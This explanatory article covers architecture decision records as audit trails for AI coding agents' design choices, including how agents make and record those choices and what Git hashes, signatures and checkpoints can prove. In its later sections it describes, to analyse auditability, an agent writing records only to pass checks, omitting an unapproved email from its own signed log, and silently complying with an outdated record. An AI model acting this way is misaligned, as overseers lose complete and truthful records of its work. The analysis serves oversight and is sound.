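# Architecture decision records as an audit trail for design choices made by AI coding agents

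## What is an architecture decision record?

An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short, dated document that states one significant software design choice, together with its context, the alternatives and the consequences. Teams usually keep their ADRs as numbered text files next to the code, so that people who join the project later can find out why the system was designed that way. The practice developed when people made the design decisions, but coding agents now make many of them. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to read, write and test code with little supervision. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) gives Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Kiro as examples. Teams also ask agents to write the ADRs. A developer who doubts a colleague's ADR can ask the colleague about it, but an agent often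 keeps no memory of an earlier session, so a later reader may have little to go on besides the text.

### Which choices count as architectural

A choice is architectural when it shapes the system as a whole and is hard to undo. For example, moving two years of customer data from one database to another can take a team months, because code all over the system depends on how the first database behaves. Michael Nygard's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post on the software company Cognitect's website, gave ADRs their name and usual form. Nygard called a decision "architecturally significant" if it affects a system's structure, dependencies, interfaces, construction techniques or non-functional characteristics, which are how well the system does its work, including how fast it runs, how secure it is and how well it handles server failures.

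Which decisions count as architectural is not sharply defined. In *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled*, Olaf Zimmermann and Oliver Kopp (2022) cite a definition based on requirements with a measurable effect on architecture and quality, but add in a note that measurable effect is usually not enough to decide. They point to further criteria, including business risk, dependence on outside systems and whether the issue has caused trouble before. The template's home page, *Markdown Any Decision Records*, advises readers not to take the word "architecture" too seriously and includes even the choice of a logging library. The 22 practitioners and academics in a focus group run by van Heesch and colleagues gave uncertainty combined with the cost of change as a related criterion for how closely a person should oversee an agent's decision.

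ADRs do not normally cover choices that a team considers implementation details, such as how one module retries a failed request. *Lore* (2026), which proposes storing decisions in the messages saved with each code change, describes these choices as far more numerous than architectural ones and the most often lost.

### Why the code does not show the reasons

Code shows which option a developer chose, but often not the reason. Suppose an email service keeps its waiting messages in Redis, a data store that holds its contents in memory. The code would look the same whether the developer needed the speed, had used Redis in a previous job or had copied a tutorial. Rejected options usually leave no trace in the code. Some decisions leave none at all, such as "ban decisions", which exclude a technology or pattern. *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) lists these among the recognised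 classes of architectural decision. *The Decision View's Role in Software Architecture Practice* (2010) says more generally that records of decisions capture aspects of an architecture that are hard to reverse-engineer from the software and that people often leave tacit.

For *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers asked 179 professional developers at Microsoft which hard questions about code they had recently asked. The answers fell into 21 categories, and rationale was the largest, with 42 reports. Fifteen developers had wanted to know why the code did not do something another way, 14 why it did it this way, and nine whether the code was intentional, an accident or a hack. These counts come from one company and rely on people's memories, and LaToza and Myers warn that they do not measure how often each question arises. Consistent with this, an earlier study by LaToza, Venolia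 and DeLine, based on two surveys and eleven interviews, found that developers put great effort into recovering implicit knowledge by exploring code and interrupting teammates, then kept what they had learned only in their heads.

Joe Runde spent the first two months of a job at IBM sifting through requirements and chasing people over chat, email and phone to work out what the team could and could not build, according to an experience report he wrote with Michael Keeling for the Agile Alliance. Researchers call this loss of design knowledge "knowledge vaporization". According to Nogueira and colleagues, its effects include broken design rules and obsolete decisions that nobody dares to retire.

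### Nygard's format

Nygard argued for writing decisions down because a newcomer who doesn't know the reasons for a puzzling old decision can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. Blind acceptance is harmless until circumstances change, but a team that accepts too many decisions without understanding them becomes afraid to change anything. Changing a decision blindly may destroy something valuable that no test covers yet.

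The remedy is one file per decision, one or two pages long, in the project's own repository. Each file has five parts:

- Title: a short noun phrase, such as "ADR 9: LDAP for Multitenant Integration".
- Context: the forces at play, whether technological, political, social or particular to the project. Nygard wanted neutral language here, facts only, with any tension between the forces stated openly.
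- Decision: the team's response to those forces, in full sentences that begin "We will".
- Status: "proposed" while the stakeholders have yet to agree, "accepted" once they have, and "deprecated" or "superseded" if a later ADR changes or reverses the decision.
- Consequences: the situation after the decision takes effect, including the unwelcome parts. The consequences of one ADR often become the context of the next.

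Teams number ADRs in sequence and do not reuse numbers. When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old file, marks it as superseded and adds a reference to the replacement. Nygard's reason was that it still matters what the decision used to be. Martin Fowler's *Architecture Decision Record* (2026) states a stricter rule, that nobody should reopen or change an accepted record, so that the collection shows which decisions governed the work and for how long. Fowler also suggests noting how confident the team was and what changes should make it reconsider. These practices are conventions, since an ADR is an ordinary text file and the format does not stop a person or an agent from editing it.

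### What the MADR template adds

Nygard's format has no separate section for rejected options, so a writer can mention them under Context or Decision, or leave them out. MADR, a Markdown template that dates from 2017, has a section for all the options considered. It comes after the problem statement and an optional list of decision drivers (the qualities and constraints that matter). The outcome follows in a fixed wording that names the chosen option and gives a justification after the word "because". Another optional section lists arguments for and against each option as "Good, because" and "Bad, because". The template also has room for the names of the people who decided and those they consulted, and for how the team will confirm that the code follows the decision.

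The example on MADR's home page records the choice of a library for writing readable tests. The options were JUnit5, Hamcrest and AssertJ, and JUnit5 was chosen because it is a standard framework and the features of the others do not justify a new dependency. A reader who doubts this choice can look up what AssertJ offers and judge whether it was worth the dependency, which would be much harder if the record mentioned only JUnit5.

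However, a list of options is useful only if the options are comparable and realistic. Zimmermann and Kopp have seen records that compare a technology with a product, or an architectural style with a protocol, and records that include pseudo-alternatives. Adding an option that nobody would have picked takes no effort and makes the choice look considered. *Use Markdown Architectural Decision Records*, a record from the open-source project JabRef, lists several rival templates and the option of having no format at all. It also refers readers to an essay on how and why to fake a rational design process.

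The extra structure takes effort. Nogueira and colleagues first scored five templates themselves, then had 33 software engineering students work with the two best, Nygard's and MADR. Nygard's had the higher overall score, which combined how easily students identified the main fields, how quickly and independently they could document a decision, how objective they found the template and whether they would recommend it. The score did not measure whether the finished records were true. Students found Nygard's format concise and MADR better for structural detail.

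### An invented record

The following invented ADR shows what a coding agent might write while building an email service. It combines Nygard's fields with MADR's options. The alternative it lists is PostgreSQL, a widely used relational database. A queue holds jobs until a worker process picks them up.

> ADR 7: Redis queue for outgoing email
>
> Date: 2 March 2026
>
> Status: Accepted
>
> Context: The service sends email in the background. Each message is a job that waits for a free worker process.
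>
> Options considered:
>
> 1. Redis queue. Good, because Redis works in memory, so it adds and removes jobs quickly. Bad, because the team must run one more server.
>
> 2. PostgreSQL table. Good, because the service already uses PostgreSQL. Bad, because workers that keep checking a table put load on the main database.
>
> Decision: We will use a Redis queue, because the system must handle 500 jobs per second.
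>
> Consequences: Email jobs do not compete with customer queries for the database. The team must monitor Redis, and a crash can lose jobs that Redis has not yet saved to disk.

A record's rationale is the set of reasons it gives for the choice, whether or not those reasons led to it. Here the rationale is mainly the clause about 500 jobs per second. A reviewer can check in the code that the service uses Redis, and can search the project's requirements for the 500 figure, but can't tell from either whether that figure led the agent to choose Redis.

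An event log and visible reasoning may also survive from the agent's session. An event log records the prompts, tool calls, file changes and test runs. For ADR 7, it might show that the agent opened a requirements file before it installed Redis, or that it never ran a speed test on PostgreSQL. Visible reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers or acts, though products often show only a summary of it. For ADR 7, the agent might have mentioned the 500 jobs there, or written only that Redis is the usual choice for queues.

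### Earlier ways of recording design reasons

People wanted to record the reasons for designs long before ADRs existed. *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (Kunz and Rittel, 1970) proposed issue-based information systems, or IBIS, to support the planning of political decisions. An issue is a question under debate, a position is a proposed answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. In the email example, the issue would be where to keep waiting jobs, and the positions would be Redis and PostgreSQL. Choosing one of them resolves the issue. Labelled links between issues show how they are related, for instance that one replaces or follows from another.

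IBIS did badly in use. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1996) describes a decade of mostly well-funded projects, including systems for the United Nations and the West German parliament, none of which got past the pilot stage. This was partly because the notation could not express that the answer to one issue depends on the answer to another, or record questions that nobody debated. Raymond McCall, a coauthor of the chapter, devised a successor that fixed both problems, but people still resisted it because the effort of recording exceeded the immediate benefit. In two design studios at the University of Colorado, students dutifully recorded their reasons until they began to draw actual buildings, after which it was practically impossible to get them to continue.

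Decades before coding agents existed, Fischer and colleagues concluded that a complete account of human designers' reasoning is neither possible nor desirable. Designers make some decisions implicitly as they work, and the reasons for those decisions are available only if someone reconstructs them afterwards.

*Questions, Options, and Criteria*, by MacLean, Young and colleagues, presents a later notation for setting out key design questions, possible answers and the criteria for comparing those answers. Designers construct this analysis as a second product alongside the artifact, to help themselves and later maintainers reason about it. The paper states plainly that the analysis, unlike earlier notation, is not meant to record the design process. An ADR is more ambiguous. It also argues for a design, but readers naturally take its date, status and "because" as an account of what happened.

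Tyree and Akerman (2005) brought the idea into mainstream software architecture with *Architecture decisions*, which urged architects to document major decisions explicitly. According to a Wikimedia comparison of templates, their fields include issue, assumptions, constraints, positions, argument, implications and related decisions, which recognisably use the vocabulary of IBIS. Nygard's format, introduced six years later, is much shorter. Van Heesch and colleagues judge that it became popular with agile teams because it is easy to adopt, but that it is less expressive for complicated decisions.

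### How often teams write and maintain ADRs

Most of the quantitative evidence on ADRs comes from one set of public GitHub projects, which Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) collected for *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), Buchgeher's team searched for Markdown files with telltale words in their names and paths, then removed false hits by hand, which left 921 repositories with at least one ADR. Adoption was low but rose every year. About half of the repositories held between one and five records, which Buchgeher and colleagues take as a sign that teams tried ADRs without settling on them, though some of these may be small projects with few decisions to record. In repositories that used ADRs more systematically, two or more people wrote the records over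 a longer period. The sample excludes private company code, where habits may differ.

Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, counted 5,800 ADRs in the same 921 repositories, a little over six per repository. They found mostly small links between ADR practice and measures of project quality, such as the time taken to resolve reported issues. About 63% of the records entered the repository already marked "accepted" or the equivalent, without ever having been "proposed". Santana Junior and colleagues take this to mean that the records bypass the deliberation they are supposed to capture. The deliberation may have happened in a meeting or a chat, but the file shows no period in which the question was open, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the reasons came before or after the choice.

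ADRs also routinely go stale, according to *Lore*, because somebody has to update them by hand as the code changes. In *Exploring the Adoption and Effectiveness of Architecture Decision Records* (Ahmeti, Linder and Wohlrab, 2023), practitioners worried about documenting too much or too little, where to put the records and how to keep them current. Teams that persist do seem to benefit. Nogueira and colleagues summarise an industrial study in which introducing ADRs raised team satisfaction and reduced reliance on individual memory.

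Most of these difficulties involve a busy person taking time to write a record that may only help a reader years later. With a coding agent, writing the record takes little time. In a focus group that van Heesch and colleagues held in July 2026, several participants named documenting architecture decisions, particularly with ADRs, as one of their most common and least controversial uses of AI.

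## How do records of a coding agent's design choices get made?

A coding agent can settle a project's framework, database and login system in a single session, without anyone asking it for reasons. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, point out that these are architectural decisions, yet almost nobody reviews them as such. After surveying six coding tools, they listed five ways in which agents make them:

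- Model selection: different language models write differently structured code, so a developer who switches models may change the architecture without meaning to.
- Task decomposition: some agents hand parts of a job to sub-agents that work on separate files, and the way the job is split becomes the way the system divides into modules.
- Default configuration: unless the developer sets explicit rules, the agent falls back on patterns from its training data.
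- Scaffolding and autonomous generation: a project template fixes the framework, database and deployment method in advance, and an agent without a template can settle all of them in response to one prompt.
- Integration protocols: the coding tool determines how the finished system connects to outside services, for example through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give models access to tools.

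This position paper does not measure how often teams review such choices. To show how a prompt affects what an agent builds, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build three versions of a customer-service chatbot from different prompts. For a bot that answers product questions from a list of frequently asked questions, Claude Code wrote 141 lines in two files. When the prompt required answers in a fixed data format, it wrote 472 lines, including a validator, a retry routine and a fallback. When the prompt gave the bot tools to search a knowledge base, look up an account and pass the customer to a person, it wrote 827 lines in six files, with a SQLite database.

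Konrad and colleagues conclude that wording alone produced different systems for the same task. That seems too strong, because a bot that looks up accounts does more than one that reads from a list. They also call the exercise an illustration rather than experimental proof. The database is more telling, because their summary of the third prompt lists three tools and no storage. The agent apparently decided for itself that the system needed a database, and which one to use.

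In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same sixty change requests under four instruction conditions. Each request added or revised a business rule in a sample web application for a veterinary clinic. The conditions were the bare request, the request plus a paragraph asking for well-structured code, an automatic check that sent badly graded changes back for one revision, and a prompt that disclosed the formula for structural cost. Sagenschneider ran each condition ten times on two versions of the application, one built with Spring, a popular Java framework, and the other with OfficeFloor, in which each rule becomes a separate function in a pipeline.

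Eleven metrics described where complexity and changes ended up in the code, such as the share of all changes that fell in a single file. For each metric, Sagenschneider averaged the runs in each condition and calculated how far the instructions had moved the result:

spread = (highest condition average − lowest condition average) ÷ mean of the four averages

In the Spring version, the single file's share was 34% with the bare request and 12% with the formula. The spread was 110%, compared with 11% in the OfficeFloor version. Across the eleven metrics, Spring's spread was 2.7 to 10 times OfficeFloor's. Total complexity varied much less, with spreads of 7% to 15% in Spring.

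The comparison between frameworks is weak evidence because Sagenschneider maintains OfficeFloor, defined the spread measure after the runs, and gave the OfficeFloor agent a guide that prescribed small separate functions. The Spring result does not depend on that comparison. For one model and one application, the same sixty rules produced differently arranged code depending on instructions that do not appear in the code.

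Nearby code also influences an agent's choices. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four agents six small choices with two acceptable answers each, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. With no relevant code to copy, the agents gave the same answer to each choice in 359 of 360 runs. When every existing example in the project used the other answer, they followed the examples, also in 359 of 360 runs. These choices are smaller than architectural ones, but here too the finished code does not show what led to them.

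Whether a record can supply the missing information depends on when it is written. It can be written before the coding, during the session, at the commit (the step that saves a change to the project's history), or later, when a model reconstructs it from the surviving evidence. A reason written down before the choice may have influenced it. The text of a post hoc rationale, which is written after the choice, cannot have influenced it but may still describe the real reasons correctly.

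### Before coding

With ADRs4AI, a toolkit by Jérémie Lumbroso, a person puts rough notes in a file, and a model turns them into ADRs and a list of open questions. Each question comes with options, a recommendation, a rationale, a stated level of confidence and a "falsifier", a finding that would prove the recommendation wrong. The person then decides each question by accepting the recommendation, overriding it or answering in some other way.

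The project's home page reproduces one such question, about how a database of facts on AI models should handle corrections. The options were to overwrite old entries, to keep every entry and append corrections, or to use a hybrid that records both when a fact was true and when somebody observed it. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended the hybrid because version history shows when a file changed, not when a fact became true. It noted that the hybrid would be the wrong choice if real cases needed further kinds of date. Lumbroso replied from a phone with only the name of the recommended option.

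This record is more informative than most because it separates the model's argument from the person's ruling and shows that the argument came first. But it doesn't include Lumbroso's own reasons, so a reader can't tell whether the argument persuaded him or he accepted it because accepting takes one tap. The home page gives this worked example but no measured results.

*Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) describes Sdlicit, a system that leads an engineer through an ADR field by field and challenges assumptions along the way. It follows the principle that engineers should make architectural decisions themselves or at least confirm them.

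Krijgsman and colleagues evaluated Sdlicit automatically and found that it produced 85.6 links between project documents, compared with 15.8 for a conventional workflow. They also replayed a project brief through the system and had a language model compare the resulting ADRs with reference records, which showed "a fair amount of matching". Neither result shows whether an ADR captures what an engineer was thinking, which would need a study with engineers.

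Both approaches cover only questions that somebody raises in advance. If an agent discovers halfway through building the email service that it needs a queue, it has to make that choice during the session unless it stops to ask.

### During the session

*Agent Decision Records (AgDR)*, by the developer me2resh, adapts the ADR for choices an agent makes while working. The agent is supposed to write a record whenever it compares options, adds a library, selects a pattern or picks a convention. Besides the usual ADR content, the format requires the time, the agent's name, the exact model and the trigger, such as a user's prompt. It excludes trivial choices and cases where the agent follows existing project conventions. The second exclusion could cover many choices, since the agents in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues readily copied nearby code.

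An instruction to the model sets the order of the steps. A version for OpenAI's Codex, me2resh's *AgDR Decision Gate*, tells the agent to analyse the options, then write the record, then implement. Teams can also require records with a pre-commit hook, a script that runs just before a commit, but the code already exists by then. An agent that skipped the earlier step could write the record just to pass the check, and a reader might not be able to tell it from one written before the code.

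The sample record on the project's page documents a choice of Vitest over Jest, both tools for testing JavaScript code. One consequence it lists is that tests run three to five times faster than with Jest, but it gives no measurement or source for the figure. If the agent wrote the record before implementing anything, as the instructions require, the figure is a prediction or general knowledge worded as a result. The project lists one adopter, a consultancy, and presents no evaluation.

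### At commit

*Lore* puts the reasons for a design choice into the commit message. Git, the version-control system that most projects use, allows labelled lines called trailers at the end of a message, and *Lore* defines a set of labels for them. "Constraint" lines hold the rules that shaped the decision, and "Rejected" lines hold dismissed alternatives with the reason for each. Others cover confidence, how easy the change is to reverse, what the author did and did not test, and instructions for whoever modifies the code next. All are optional.

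The paper's example is a fix for users being logged out during long operations. One trailer records that the agent rejected a longer login period because it would violate security policy. Another records that the agent rejected a background refresh because of a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two processes. In the email service, the equivalent might be "Rejected: PostgreSQL table | workers would load the main database".

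A commit message stays attached to the exact change it describes, unlike a separate ADR file. Constraints recorded in the message can still lapse, and *Lore* includes a command to search for those that may be out of date. *Lore* also assumes that the agent still has its reasons available at commit time and only needs to write them down. But the code already exists by then, so the message may be a post hoc rationale even when the agent writes it within seconds of finishing.

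*Lore* has no evaluation yet, but it proposes a six-month comparison of two teams on the same project, one using the trailers and one using ordinary commit messages. The comparison would measure, among other things, how often agents succeed and how often they suggest an approach that someone has already rejected. *Lore* concedes that reviewers may approve poor entries.

### Reconstruction by another model

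If nobody recorded a design choice when it was made, a team can ask a model to write the record later. How much the model can recover depends on the material it has to work from.

*AgenticAKM* (Dhar, Vaidhyanathan and Varma, 2026) describes a system that drafts ADRs from a repository. In the version it tested, one agent summarises the code and another checks the summary against it. A third agent then identifies the important decisions and drafts ADRs, and a fourth reviews the drafts. Rejected work goes back for up to three rounds. The paper compares this system with a single prompt containing key files from the repository.

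Thirteen participants submitted 29 repositories that they knew well and rated the resulting ADRs without knowing which method had produced them. AgenticAKM's records averaged 3.8 with GPT-5 and 3.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a five-point scale for overall quality, compared with 3.3 for the single prompt with either model. The participants also rated relevance, coherence, completeness and conciseness. They did not rate whether the stated reasons were the ones that had led to the decisions, although some had worked on the code and might have known. One participant praised the records for reflecting "actual architectural reasoning". A model that reconstructed ADR 7 this way would find Redis in the code and could plausibly give speed as the reason, because people often choose Redis for speed, even if nobody had considered it in this case.

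Other researchers search for reasons that people did write down. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examines 63 commits from five open-source Java projects, along with related issue reports, pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) and other documents. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change, while the need behind it and the alternatives were more often in issues and pull requests. For instance, one commit message in the web library OkHttp states that the change drops support for a network feature. The reason, that a fault in Android could crash programs, is in two issue reports, one of which also includes the workarounds developers considered.

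Argus, a tool by Sun and colleagues, picks out sentences about the goal, need and alternatives for a code change, then summarises them. On 50 commits not used to develop it, Argus found 93.2% of the sentences that human readers had marked, but only 51.4% of the sentences it selected were ones the readers had marked. Twelve Java programmers found the summaries useful for understanding unfamiliar changes.

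Argus has an advantage over a method that infers reasons from code, because a reader can trace a summary to a sentence somebody wrote during the work. But the commits date from 2021 or earlier. If agents now also write the issues and pull requests, the sentences Argus collects would need checking too.

Session logs are another source. GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026) announces a tool that loads the logs of an agent's earlier work, so that a developer can ask what changed, what the agent validated and why. Logged events can support the answer about what changed, but unless the agent stated its reasons during the session, the answer about why is an interpretation of those events written afterward.

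### Event logs, visible reasoning and decision records

An event log shows what a coding agent did, but not necessarily why, though product descriptions often treat it as an explanation. GitHub announced in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) that each commit by its cloud agent now carries a permanent link to the full logs, "so you can understand why Copilot made a change". The link makes it much easier to find out what happened. But if the log shows that the agent opened a requirements file and then installed Redis, that sequence alone doesn't establish whether the file prompted the choice or the agent would have used Redis anyway.

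At each commit, Entire saves the prompts, the agent's responses, the tool calls and the list of changed files in the project's own repository, and adds a trailer to the commit message that points to them. Entire's *Checkpoints* page lists Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI among the supported agents. If the capture fails or starts late, a developer can attach the session afterwards. *Lore* describes a similar project, git-ai, which links individual lines of AI-written code to the agent, the model and the transcript of the original prompts.

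A full transcript may not include the model's full reasoning. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that the visible thinking text is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". A setting can omit even the summary. Developers receive the complete reasoning only in encrypted form, which, according to Anthropic's support pages, they send back with each later message so that Claude has the full context. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, a user describes finding a 600-character signature and no reasoning text in the session logs that Claude Code had saved to disk. A tool that archives such logs could preserve every prompt and tool call but none of the reasoning.

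The documentation for Copilot is less specific. GitHub says session logs show the agent's "internal reasoning" and the tools it used. If the agent runs on a Claude model, the logs would ordinarily contain at most Anthropic's summary of that reasoning.

The decision record is a separate document because significant design choices are not marked among the several hundred steps in a log or in a reasoning summary. With coding agents, a model usually selects these choices and states the reasons for them. Konrad and colleagues suggest extracting decisions from agents' reasoning traces and saving them as ADRs. If only a summary of the reasoning is available, the ADR would be based on that summary, and a reader could not check it against the original reasoning.

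### Later agents take records as instructions

Agents are now the main readers of some of these records. *Lore* calls for an agent to load a file's decision history before changing the file and to skip the alternatives marked "Rejected". This saves work if the rejection was sound. But if an earlier agent dismissed PostgreSQL for a reason it never tested, later agents may not reconsider PostgreSQL.

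Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly written rules steer agents. They asked two agents to add a feature to a small project in which all the existing code went against a target option. Without guidance, none of 60 runs produced working code that used the target. With an example of the target, 38 did. With a written rule that named the target and gave it priority over existing code, 59 did. A rule also worked when it was in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads automatically. In four open-source projects, a rule in such a file raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

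An ADR is normally just a file in a folder, but an instruction file can tell agents to follow it as a rule. *Coding agents love decision records*, a developer's blog post, quotes one project's wording: "Treat accepted ADRs as binding." The developer has seen agents follow accepted decisions more rigidly than a person would. In one case, an ADR still described an outdated way of organising storage as mandatory. The agent added another layer of code to make the new feature comply with the ADR, without pointing out the mismatch.

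This is one person's experience, and Zhu and colleagues tested explicit rules, not ADRs with mistaken reasons, but their results make the anecdote easy to believe. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that an outdated fact can be worse than a missing one, since an agent treats it as current and acts on it confidently. It also cites a controlled evaluation in which files such as AGENTS.md did not generally improve agents' success at tasks and raised the cost of running the agents by about a fifth. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can follow a rule closely without doing the job any better.

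The blog post addresses this by telling the agent to stop and discuss any conflict between its task and an accepted ADR, and to treat superseded ADRs only as history. The same instructions keep each ADR short, with only the current text in the file and earlier versions in the Git history. This suits an agent, which needs the current decision, but is less convenient for a person who wants to know what the team believed when it made the decision. It also departs from Fowler's rule that nobody should change an accepted record.

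Suppose the agent in the email service misread a requirement, and the system never had to handle 500 jobs per second. A year later, another agent has to reduce the number of servers. If it treats ADR 7 as binding, it may keep Redis because of the 500 figure and then write a new ADR that cites the old one as context.

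## What does a traceable record guarantee?

A record is traceable if a reader can follow links in both directions between a requirement, the decision that answers it, the commits that implement it and the tests that check the result. In the email service, a reader could start from the requirement for 500 jobs per second and find ADR 7, the commit that added Redis and a load test, or start from a line of code that connects to Redis and work back to the requirement. A reader who follows the links forward may find a requirement that nobody has tested, and one who follows them backward may find code with no recorded reason.

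Links make records much easier to find and compare, but an agent can write "see ADR 7" in a commit message whether or not ADR 7 influenced the code. A team can use Git, with some outside help, to show that nobody has altered the linked documents since a certain point, but it needs other evidence to show that the documents are complete or true.

### How Git exposes later edits

Git identifies everything it stores by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. Git's documentation describes how these hashes build on each other. For ADR 7, the steps are:

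1. Git stores the text of ADR 7 as an object. The object's ID is a hash of its type and contents.
2. Git stores the folder as a list of file names and their IDs. The folder's own ID is a hash of that list.
3. The commit contains the ID of the project's top folder, the ID of the previous commit (its parent), the names of the author and committer, two dates and a message. The commit's ID is a hash of all of these.
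4. The next commit contains this commit's ID, and so on up to the latest one.

In short:

commit ID = hash(top folder's ID, parent commit's ID, author, committer, dates, message)

Suppose someone edits the history to change 500 to 50 in ADR 7. The file gets a new ID, and so do its folder, its commit and every later commit. A colleague who noted the latest commit ID before the edit will find that it no longer matches.

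An ordinary correction leaves both versions in the Git history, because the developer edits the file and makes a new commit. vensas' *Why Architecture Docs Always Go Stale, and What Helps* (2026), a blog post from a German software company, describes an automatic check that relies on this history. It compares each decided ADR with the first version committed with a decided status. Any change to the context, options, decision or consequences requires a new ADR. The company had first stored a hash inside each ADR, but someone had to renew it after every decision, and a developer there then realised that Git already held the data.

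The check enforces Fowler's rule that nobody should change an accepted record. One drawback vensas lists is that the check protects a decision only from its first commit onward. Before that commit, an agent could rewrite the reasons in ADR 7 five times, and the repository would contain only the last draft.

### Rewritten history and outside checkpoints

Git's chain of hashes does not stop anyone from replacing the whole chain. The stored objects never change, but a branch is a movable name for a commit. When a developer amends the latest commit, Git creates a new commit with the same parent and moves the branch to it. A person or agent with enough access can also alter an older record, such as ADR 7, rebuild every later commit and point the branch at the result. Every hash in the new chain is correct because Git calculated it from the altered text.

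The old commits remain for a while on the machine where this happened, and a local log called the reflog still points to them. But Git does not share reflogs with other copies of the repository, and it may delete the old commits once the log entries expire.

To detect the replacement, a reader needs an ID from the original chain. An outside checkpoint can provide one. It is a copy of a recent commit ID, held by someone whoever rewrites the history does not control, such as another team, a hosting company or a public timestamping service. A checkpoint covers only the commits that existed when it was made, so if the agent rewrote ADR 7 before the first checkpoint, the checkpoint protects the rewritten version.

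### What a signature adds

Anyone can calculate a hash, but creating a digital signature requires a private key. The signer's software uses the key to sign a particular commit, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that commit. Since the commit contains its parent's ID, the signature also covers the history before it.

The names in an unsigned commit are weak evidence of who made it, because Git lets a local user set both the author and the committer, as GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* explains. *Protecting Code Integrity with PGP*, a guide on Linux.com, describes impersonating a developer who signs commits as nearly impossible unless the impostor has access to the developer's keys. The guide predates coding agents that run on the developer's own laptop and may have that access.

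A hosting service can provide partial evidence of when a commit was made. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, when GitHub verifies the signature on a newly uploaded commit, it stores the result and the time in an entry that nobody can edit and that remains even if the owner later revokes the key. For anyone who trusts GitHub, the entry shows that the commit existed by that time. If ADR 7 is dated 2 March but GitHub first verified its commit on 20 April, the commit may have sat on a laptop for seven weeks, or someone may have backdated it. Teams can lose this evidence when they use "Rebase and merge", because GitHub creates modified copies of the commits and cannot sign them for the original committer.

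The dates in a commit are weak evidence of when it was made, because Git lets whoever creates the commit set both the author date and the committer date. The order of commits is better evidence, because each commit contains its parent's ID and so the parent must exist first. For example, if the commit that adds ADR 7 is an ancestor of the commit that adds Redis, the ADR was committed first. However, an agent can write the Redis code before the ADR and still commit the ADR first.

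A valid signature identifies a key, and through it an account, but not the process that made the design choice. GitHub marks commits signed by an authenticated bot as "Verified". For a coding agent, that mark shows which application submitted the commit, but not which model the application was running, what the prompt was or whether a person had already made the decision. If the agent signs with a developer's key, its commit looks the same as one the developer wrote.

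### Why an unaltered log may be incomplete

Hashes, signatures and checkpoints protect a record's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since they first appeared. They don't guarantee completeness, which requires the record to contain everything it should. For example, a team could preserve ADR 7 perfectly and still have no record of the agent's choice of login system.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examine this problem for statements that companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Borrowing from the rules for professional audits, they call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

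- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period it covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the rule for deciding.

The rule allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

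The equivalent claim for ADRs might be "our agents record every significant design choice". To make it auditable, a team would first have to define "significant", perhaps as any new database or outside library. It could then pick a month, name the ADR folder and the build server's list of libraries as the records, and agree that a new library without an ADR contradicts the claim. This narrower claim can be checked, but it covers much less than the original because many architectural choices add no library. Zhao and colleagues narrow their own example in the same way, to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of one policy.

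In one part of that example, an agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every integrity check, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. Zhao and colleagues prove that no amount of signing can fix this. In their model, the company and its agent write and sign their own log, and they may omit actions but never invent them. Independent parties, such as the team running the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through their systems.

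The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends emails A and B, both with approval, and logs both. In the second, it also sends email C without approval and does not log it. Suppose that no independent record covers C. Then:

1. The auditor receives identical documents in both histories.
2. A rule that reads only those documents must give the same verdict in both.
3. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
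4. So a rule that never gives a wrong verdict has to answer "undecidable".

Signatures and hash chains can't show which history occurred, because they authenticate only the entries for A and B, which are the same in both. An outside checkpoint of the log can't show it either, because C was never in the log.

The proof applies only where an action can happen without leaving an independent trace, so it does not apply if every email has to pass through a gateway. A claim is also easier to contradict than to support. If the log of approvals is complete, one unapproved email is enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every email. Zhao and colleagues constructed their case as a teaching example and have not tested the method in an audit.

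Independent traces are harder to obtain for design choices than for emails. The repository would show the new database even if the agent wrote no ADR. But if the agent briefly considered PostgreSQL and rejected it, that may leave no trace outside its session.

Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, but does not specify which records would settle a given claim. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices. It covers a coding agent only if the agent's use or the product it belongs to counts as high-risk, which ordinary software development normally does not.

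### An experiment with false logs

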